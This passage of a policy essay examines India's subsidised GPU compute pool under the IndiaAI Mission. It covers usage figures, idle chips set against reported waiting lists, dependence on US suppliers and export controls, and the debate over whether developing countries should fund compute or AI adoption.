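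By March 2025 the average winning bid was ₹115 per chip-hour, and the government would cover up to 40% of the cost, according to a parliamentary answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025). A user who received the full subsidy would pay about ₹69, close to the ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) that ministers now quote. The ₹115 average covers very different processors. Aryan (2026) reports in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* that the winning bid for an H100 was around ₹140, so a user with the same subsidy would pay about ₹84.

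The IndiaAI Mission aimed for 10,000 chips and had "onboarded" 38,231 by March 2026, according to IANS (2026), though onboarded chips are not necessarily running. According to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, suppliers had installed about 17,300 chips as of June 2025, when the government had approved more than 34,000.

#### Who has used it

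By March 2026 the government had approved 190 projects, of which 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small businesses, and 36 to academics, students and other researchers. By August it had approved 237, with 9.3 million chip-hours between them, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool could deliver that many chip-hours in about ten days.

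The total probably leaves out the largest user, the start-up Sarvam AI, which received 4,096 H100s under a separate grant. Reports at the time of the award said Sarvam would have the chips for six months. In that time it could have used about 18 million chip-hours, nearly twice as many as all the other projects together. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other supported developers have launched speech, video and multilingual models.

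#### Idle chips and waiting lists

Even so, much of the pool has gone unused. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reports that users were running only a fifth of the chips on the government's portal in March 2026, and attributes this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. A senior official told Aryan in October that there was "not enough uptake" in India. The government now plans to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates.

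Yet in the same month, Indian companies were complaining that they couldn't get chips. In *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, Kawale and Srivastav (2026) describe waits of three to four months. The payments company Juspay had the money but expected to wait three to six months. India faces no general licence requirement, and an investor they interviewed attributed the delays to demand outstripping supply.

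The two accounts could both be true if the pool offers the wrong kind of access. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) quotes a cloud consultant who says a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to adapt a model on the pool's chips. A research manager in Bengaluru told Singh that many of the chips suit inference better than frontier training, and that running the machines reliably was harder than buying them. A company like Juspay wants processors it can control for years, which a week's lease doesn't provide.

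The government now intends to buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 chips from their suppliers and distribute it to users itself. At the earlier average of ₹115 per chip-hour, those 438 million chip-hours would cost about ₹50 billion, almost half the mission's original budget. Suppliers would have a secure income, but taxpayers would pay for any idle chips.

Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) that India is already spending too much on compute. He cites an analysis that puts compute subsidies at over 40% of the mission's budget. He says companies around the world are making compute cheaper anyway, while nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. His point about data is convincing, but a falling long-run price doesn't help a company that needs chips this quarter and can't get any. The mission also spent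 only ₹192 million of a revised budget of ₹1.73 billion in its first year, according to ThePrint.

#### The chips are still foreign

The pool gives more Indians access to compute, but India still depends on American suppliers because the chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The government's Digital India programme acknowledges in *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that such processors are "primarily manufactured in one country". India is designing its own processors, but the chip factory Tata is building in Gujarat will make circuits of 28 to 110 nanometres, several generations behind the process TSMC uses for the H100.

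If BIS added India to the November list, the installed chips would keep working, but the pool's suppliers would need licences for replacements. The pool therefore gives India a few years of security. The limit on remote access also affects the plan to sell idle capacity abroad, if Chinese companies are among the customers.

### Should poor countries spend on adoption first?

David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, advises most developing countries against large hardware programmes. In November 2026, he argued that the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policies is often poorly measured, and that governments with high debts have a better, achievable option, which is to improve governance and create conditions for businesses to use existing AI productively.

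The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* likewise recommends cheap, task-specific "small AI" in local languages over frontier models. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also expects the real gains to come from adoption. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* summarizes his view that the race to build the biggest model is "a fool's errand" for low- and middle-income countries.

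Critics of the compute divide answer that those who use computing power remain dependent on those who own it. The United Nations University calls for development aid that treats data centres, connectivity and AI training the way earlier programmes treated roads and ports. A Brookings essay on Africa warns that the continent could export raw data as it once exported raw minerals, while others design the models. But it recommends proceeding in stages, starting with rules on data, which is closer to Grigorian's position than the warning suggests.

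The economist Rafael Proenca gives the most direct argument for ownership, though he isn't writing about chip controls. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026), he assumes that AI becomes powerful enough for robots to drive economic growth. He argues that whoever owns the robots then gets rich, so poor countries should help their companies accumulate AI-enhanced machines. His argument depends on that assumption, and it supports investment in productive equipment more than in national data centres. For example, a Vietnamese factory that buys intelligent machinery both adopts AI and owns capital.

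Grigorian's argument is more convincing for the poorest countries. Even the UN plan would start with cloud access and a small amount of local compute, and India's experience shows that a government can gather chips faster than users can put them to use. The critics' answer is more convincing for middle-income countries with steady demand, where owning chips can be cheaper than renting them and builds skills that renting doesn't.

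### Which remedy fits which obstacle?

| Main obstacle | Remedies that would help | Remedy that would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Licence delays or refusals, as in Brazil or Vietnam | Published criteria, a right of review, an exemption for small orders | A fund, since money can't buy a chip that BIS won't license |
| Presumption of denial, as in Haiti or South Sudan | A public-interest exemption, a regional centre in a neighbouring country | A national chip pool |
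| Lack of money | The UN fund, shared centres, subsidised rental | Changes to the controls |
| Unreliable electricity | Investment in the grid, cloud services, a regional centre where power is steady | A national chip pool |
| Too few skilled people or paying users | Training, local data, support for adoption | More chips |
| Fear that Washington will cut off supply | Local copies of open-weight models, several suppliers, binding international oversight | A pool of American chips, beyond the first few years |

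Many countries face several of these obstacles at once, so the order of remedies matters. South Sudan lacks money and electricity as well as licences, so neither a change in the rules nor a UN fund would be enough by itself. A share in a centre in Nairobi, and training for the people who would use it, could come first because they don't require a change in American policy or a new power station in Juba.
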